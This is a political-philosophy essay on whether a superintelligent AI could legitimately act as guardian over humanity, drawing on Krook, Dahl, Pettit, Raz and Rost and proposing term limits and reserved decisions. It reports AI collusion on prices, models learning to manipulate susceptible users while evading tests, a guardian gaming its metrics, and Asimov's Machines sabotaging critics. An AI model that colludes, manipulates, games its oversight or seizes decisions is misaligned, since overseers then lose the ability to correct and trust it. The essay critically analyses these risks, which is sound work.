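Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that acts in humanity's best interests. He expects people to hand over their decisions gradually, as they already let Spotify choose songs and dating apps suggest partners. Eventually it becomes "illogical" for anyone to choose for themselves and get a worse life, and institutions start to prefer the machine's decisions to human ones. The AGI has then placed the whole human race under a conservatorship. Krook writes that the AGI would be "entirely justified in doing so" because humans would make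 worse decisions.

He doesn't welcome this. He thinks nothing can compensate people for losing their autonomy, and he compares contented humans under an AGI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery liked to describe. But if nothing can compensate for the loss, better decisions cannot justify it either.

The law also does not allow someone to take over an adult's decisions just because they would decide better. An adult who meets the threshold of capacity keeps the right to decide for herself. A superintelligence would improve the best advice available to her without reducing her own understanding. Krook's main example is the conservatorship of Britney Spears, which he says followed a series of bad decisions, but under English law unwise decisions alone do not show incapacity.

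There are two better arguments for Krook's step. One is that the world might become too complicated for people to meet the threshold. Someone may be as clever as ever but unable to understand a contract or medical treatment that an AI has designed. This could happen with some decisions, but patients already consent to anaesthetics without knowing how the drugs work, because they need to understand only the main risks and benefits. English law also requires that people be given help with deciding, and a superintelligence should be very good at giving it.

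The other argument is that bad decisions hurt other people. Krook cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If that result holds up, a government might reasonably stop people driving. But the ban would protect other road users, and governments already take licences from dangerous drivers without appointing guardians for them. Krook also imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a wet night. If the car refuses because the owner might get hurt, it is acting as her guardian, and an accurate estimate of the risk does not give it that authority.

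### Dahl and Pettit on benevolent rulers

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" for rule by a minority who supposedly know the public good, as in Plato's *Republic*. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) gives the idea two chapters. In an essay drawn from his book on nuclear weapons, Dahl says such rulers would need moral knowledge of the right ends, technical knowledge of how to reach them, and virtue, by which he means the ability and will to pursue them. He doubted that any group had all three. Physicists can estimate the effects of a nuclear strike, but they cannot work out from physics how much risk a country should accept to deter one.

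Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, discusses two more of Dahl's arguments. Dahl argues that even people who know the moral truth may not act on it unless the public controls them, and that only the public can decide who belongs to the elite. Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others, and questions the moral case for universal suffrage.

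A superintelligence would make Shaveko's reply much stronger on technical knowledge, but it would not settle who should choose the goals or prove that the AI has the necessary virtue. Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving it up. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can still get a second opinion or stop the treatment. Under guardianship she loses the power to take the decision back, which she needs most if she misjudged the doctor.

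The philosopher Sean Donahue thinks that even faultless rule by an AI would deprive people of something, which J. Stone's summary of his paper describes as the opportunity for collective moral achievement. A country that abolishes slavery after a long argument has achieved something that it would not have achieved if a wise ruler had ordered it. This loss is real, though the enslaved people would surely have preferred to be freed sooner by the ruler's order.

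The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the ruler's power itself. In his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. His well-known example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges nearly all her wishes but could refuse any of them.

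Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a friendly superintelligence would leave people alone only because it wanted to, so they would live like the pets of a kind owner. This objection would be weaker if the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to interfere wrongly, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could. He concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

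The philosopher Thomas Simpson has argued that Pettit's standard makes freedom impossible, because the rest of society could always combine against any one person. A defender of Pettit can answer that a crowd that might combine is not yet an agent with a will of its own. A superintelligence would be such an agent, so Simpson's objection does little to defend a superintelligent guardian against Pettit's standard.

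Pettit thought the law could keep parents from dominating their children by limiting parental power so that it served the child. A superintelligent guardian might similarly avoid dominating people if somebody could check it.

### Why the checks fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether anyone could. He gives the AI a modest job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and assumes that it is trying to do that job. Human governments keep all their other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which also needs regular renewal. He then applies six tests:

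- **Legitimacy:** can citizens assess and accept the justification for its authority?
- **Accountability:** can someone demand explanations and impose consequences?
- **Corrigibility:** can humans correct it or shut it down?
- **Non-domination:** can people effectively contest its decisions?
- **Subsidiarity:** does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot?
- **Resilience:** can the rest of the system cope if it fails?

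Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of them for structural reasons, so the failures would persist however engineers build it. It fails on legitimacy because people may be unable to understand its reasoning even if they can inspect every step. It fails on non-domination because its power comes from superior ability, which no institutional reform would remove. He thinks these two problems need new political theory. Better design might solve the other two structural failures, subsidiarity and resilience. Accountability and corrigibility depend on unsolved technical problems.

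His most useful point is that the tests are connected. One check can make up for another's weakness. A central bank may reveal little of its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, look at the inflation figures and choose a successor. If legislators cannot judge a superintelligence's work, they cannot follow its reasons, tell whether its answers are honest or know when to punish it, so legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together.

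Suppose three checks on the guardian each miss one serious abuse in five. If they fail independently, only 8 abuses in 1,000 get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all rely on the same human judgment and always fail together, 200 in 1,000 get past, and a fourth check of the same kind would not help. Even enforcers with separate budgets and loyalties could all make the same mistake.

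Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something that no human can match. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is a fair reply about the tests, but his conclusion also depends on how he defines a "radical" gap in ability. He calls the gap radical once overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough to sustain the checks, so the definition already implies that the checks fail. Nobody knows how large the gap can become before this happens.

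People can sometimes judge experts who know much more than they do. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. But the judges could have understood the story if they had read it, and they could rely on verified quotations. The result suggests that humans may be able to oversee a more capable AI for longer than Rost's definition implies, though it cannot show that they could oversee a superintelligence.

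### Authority as a service and authority as a trust

Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems better suited to a guardian that humans cannot understand. In his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do, better than they would by using their own judgment. A climber has reason to avoid an avalanche, so she should obey a good mountain guide even if she cannot judge the snow herself.

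Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but points out that people must be able to assess the guide's record. Climbers can compare how often different guides' clients come home. But if a superintelligence has changed the whole economy, nobody can observe how people would have fared without it.

Raz also added a condition that answers Krook. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. That is plausible for the dose of a medicine but not for the choice of a spouse, so even a perfect matchmaker would have no authority to arrange marriages. At most, the service conception supports a guardian whose powers are limited in ways that depend on the decision and the person making it.

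The legal scholar Evan Fox-Decent uses fiduciary theory to argue that a state's authority comes from its obligations to its people and doesn't depend on their consent. This fits guardianship well, since children don't consent to having parents. The theory also offers useful rules from trust law, such as a ban on conflicts of interest and a duty to keep accounts. But Rost notes that it requires the people being protected to be able to assess the fiduciary and revoke its power. People who can't do this have to rely on the fiduciary's promise.

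In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that if humans gave AIs purely protective rights, they could not credibly promise to keep honouring them as AIs became more capable. Such rights help AIs at humans' expense. By the same reasoning, a guardian whose power keeps growing would find it hard to convince its wards that it will keep its promises.

Salib and Goldstein prefer trade, which gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. They think humans might have something to sell even after AIs surpass them at every task, because an AI's time could be too valuable to spend on less important work. If so, humans would have leverage that wards normally lack, and would be unwise to give it up in exchange for care.

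### Several AI guardians

Humans might also have AIs check one another. Rost examines only a single AI but suggests that any workable arrangement would need several. One could run the health service, for instance, while another audited the first and a third argued for patients who complained. Unlike human overseers, the auditor would be able to judge the first AI's work.

The AIs could collude against the humans, much as Carrie Buck's lawyer worked with her opponents. They might do this without making a deal. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets and found that the models soon kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Guardians could similarly learn not to expose one another's mistakes, because doing so makes humans trust all of them less.

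An AI auditor could also share the guardian's blind spots. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If an auditor makes the same mistakes as the AI it audits, the two can fail together.

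The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that collusion among AIs is fragile if developers give them different training, information and tasks and keep them from communicating freely, since one defector can expose the rest. This makes several guardians a better safeguard than one. But humans would have to keep the guardians separate and decide which to believe when they disagreed, and rival guardians might settle their disagreements by force.

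### Shaping what the wards want

A guardian who must respect a ward's wishes can still change those wishes. Parents, for example, strongly influence what their children grow up to want. But most children are also influenced by teachers, friends and books, whereas a superintelligent guardian might select or supply nearly everything that people read and hear.

Weak AI systems already influence opinions. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The people who used it moved towards its view in their writing and in a later survey. The experiment did not show whether the change lasted.

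An AI can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others, so a test on typical users would have missed the problem. A guardian rewarded for keeping its wards satisfied might likewise find it easier to make them content with less than to give them what they want.

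A guardian that could shape people's wishes would undermine several of the legal standards. A court that asks what a patient would have chosen, or whether a care-home resident is happy to stay, assumes that the guardian did not shape the answer. People could record their wishes before the guardian took over, but they would later learn more and change their minds for good reasons. Banning all influence would not work either, because even explaining dialysis to a patient may change what she wants.

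A better safeguard might be to let some communities live outside the guardian's influence and compare their wishes with everyone else's. They would have to volunteer, since they might give up benefits, and volunteers could differ from the rest to begin with. The comparison would still give humans some evidence that did not come from the guardian.

The guardian could also distort the evidence of its performance. In Minnesota, guardians already write the reports that courts use to judge them. A superintelligence could predict how inspectors would measure its performance and improve its scores without improving people's lives. Rost thinks the superintelligence might also be the only one able to tell whether the measurements still reflected what people cared about.

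Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* retells Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which four computers called the Machines run the world economy and seem to make occasional costly errors. The errors turn out to be deliberate sabotage of people who are conspiring against the Machines. The Machines are acting for humanity's good, but an auditor who counted their errors would not notice that they were disabling their critics.

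### Four ways out

Human wards have left guardianship in four main ways, and each would demand something different of people under a superintelligence.

| Way out | Wards who left this way | What humans would need |
|---|---|---|
| Maturing | Children | Adult competence, or enhancement if the standard is higher |
| Recovering | Adults who regained capacity | To relearn skills they had lost |
| Winning support | The Menominee and Tanganyika | Allies whom the guardian could not ignore |
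| Release | Iraq in 1932 | A guardian willing to give up power |

Whether humans could mature enough to leave guardianship depends on the standard they must meet. A child can leave when she reaches the legal age of adulthood, even if she is not as wise as her parents. If ordinary adult competence is enough, most humans already qualify and should not be wards. But if they must match the superintelligence, they will never leave without changing what they are.

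Some people hope to leave wardship through enhancement, such as brain implants or genetic changes. Existing implants help some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, which is very far from making anyone superintelligent. The guardian might control the technology, and might improve faster than people could. The first people enhanced could also leave wardship and become guardians of everyone else. Enhancement may eventually be worth having, but making freedom depend on it would punish anyone who preferred not to be enhanced.

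Recovering abilities would matter only if people had lost them under the guardian's care. Winning outside support would be harder. The Menominee could appeal to Congress, and Julius Nyerere could put Tanganyika's case to the United Nations, but there may be no such body above a superintelligence. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign. A court order restoring people's rights would have little effect if the guardian could ignore it. Other AIs would be the most likely allies, but they might want something in return.

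That leaves release, which is why several proposals try to build it in from the beginning.

### Terms, reviews and reserved decisions

The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to conditions that a superintelligence would not meet: a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens, lived among them and cared about his reputation. Even in Rome the restraint did not last, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

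A fixed term would still be better than an indefinite one, because humans would not have to prove anything for it to end. The term should also be short. Goertzel's AI Nanny could rule for up to 200 years, by which time nobody alive would remember how people had governed themselves. After ten or fifteen years, many people would still have experience of self-government. But the guardian's power must actually lapse when the term ends, for example because humans control its electricity or computing hardware. If the deadline exists only in the guardian's goals, humans would be relying on those goals to end its rule.

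Periodic review is more flexible, and Rost includes mandatory renewal in his model. He warns that democratic approval could become a formality once people were unable to challenge the guardian. Requiring the guardian to prove that people still needed it would help, whereas most adult wards have to prove that they no longer need a guardian. Reviewers could also suspend its authority over one area, such as schools, for a year and see how people managed. This would give people practice and give reviewers evidence that did not depend on the guardian's report.

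Humans might also permanently reserve some decisions for themselves. Raz's condition suggests that these should include personal choices, such as whom to marry, where deciding for oneself matters at least as much as deciding correctly. They should also include decisions about ending the guardianship or changing the guardian's goals, since losing control of either could make every other safeguard useless.

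Rost describes three ways reserved powers could erode. The AI might exceed its authority in a crisis and get approval afterwards because it had succeeded. It might find that its work depended on matters outside its remit, as a health service depends on housing and diet. Or legislators might see how well it did one job and vote to give it another. He suggests crisis rules agreed in advance, an independent body to judge boundaries, and constitutional limits that are hard to change.

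Such limits need to be binding. Under a European Union procedure, national parliaments can object when they think a proposed law takes over matters that countries could handle themselves. Twelve did so in 2012, over a proposal about the right to strike and other collective action. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but denied that the objection was the reason, and the rules would have let the Commission proceed anyway.

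Voluntary transfers of power may be the hardest to prevent, because each could be popular and sensible. A constitution could apply Dahl's distinction by letting people delegate almost any decision for a limited time, while barring them from giving up the power to take it back. If the guardian really did know better, people would sometimes suffer seriously from their own mistakes in the areas they kept.

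### Losing the ability to take over

The power to take decisions back from a guardian is useful only if people can still make them. Krook fears that skills will waste away from disuse. He cites a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which 319 office and professional workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI. Those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and the survey could not show whether trust in AI caused the difference.

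A better-known 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' performance. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

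The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI's help, but they may also have been more rushed, because the number of examinations rose by almost three-quarters. The study also did not assign patients at random. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. Since such systems usually raise the detection rate, the patients or working conditions had probably changed as well. Three months is also too short to show whether any lost skill would return.

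Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about learning. In a 2026 study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50% on a later test of their understanding, compared with 67% for the others. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the control group once they lost access to it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

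These studies show that reliance can stop people learning and that the design of the AI matters, but not that experienced adults, let alone humanity, would lose skills permanently. A good guardian could act more like Bastani's tutor and let people practise, just as airlines have pilots fly by hand on some flights. It would arguably have a duty to do so. In the Willowbrook case, Judge Judd came to accept that an institution harms people by letting them lose their skills.

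Even well-practised humans could not take over work that only a superintelligence understood. Doctors who kept up today's skills, for example, could provide today's medicine but not the guardian's more advanced treatments. Ending the guardianship might then mean going back to an older standard of care and accepting that some patients would die who could have lived, a loss that would grow the better the guardian did its job.

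### Could permanent wardship be acceptable?

Immanuel Kant would have blamed people who drifted into dependence on a superintelligent guardian. In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), he described minority, the legal condition of a child, as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He called it self-incurred when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. He wrote that people find it comfortable to have a book think for them and a doctor choose their diet. Their guardians then warn them that walking alone is dangerous, although, in Kant's view, people would learn to walk after a few falls.

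This is a good description of the slide Krook predicts, but it does not apply to someone who cannot decide. The philosopher Eva Kittay writes about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs lifelong care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that dependence is a normal part of human life and that a person's worth does not rest on her ability to reason. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) likewise criticises philosophers for writing as if people were always healthy adults, when everyone begins life dependent on others and many people end it that way.

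Kittay is right that a permanent ward can live with dignity. She also denies that unequal power is always domination. For her, domination is the abuse of such power, so a mother who cares well for a daughter who will never be independent is not dominating her. Pettit could reply that the daughter is safe only if others can step in when the care goes wrong. Kittay's account describes good care better, but Pettit's explains why even a loving family needs some outside check.

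Neither Kittay nor MacIntyre gives a reason to make wards of people who can run their own lives. Kittay did not take away decisions that her daughter Sesha could have made. MacIntyre thinks parents should help children become independent reasoners as far as they can, and that people who receive care should also be able to give it. It is unclear what humans could give a guardian that needed nothing from them. Human carers have been helpless and may be again, but a superintelligence would not share that experience.

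Humans under a superintelligence would be much less able than their guardian but, by the ordinary legal standard, still capable of making most of their own decisions. Kant's objection therefore applies to them, unless wardship is the only way to survive. Even then, Kant's essay gives a reason not to make it permanent. He argued that a contract by clergymen binding themselves and the people to an unchangeable creed would be void, because one generation may not prevent the next from correcting earlier mistakes. By the same reasoning, parents who accepted a guardian to save their children's lives would still owe those children a way to end the arrangement.
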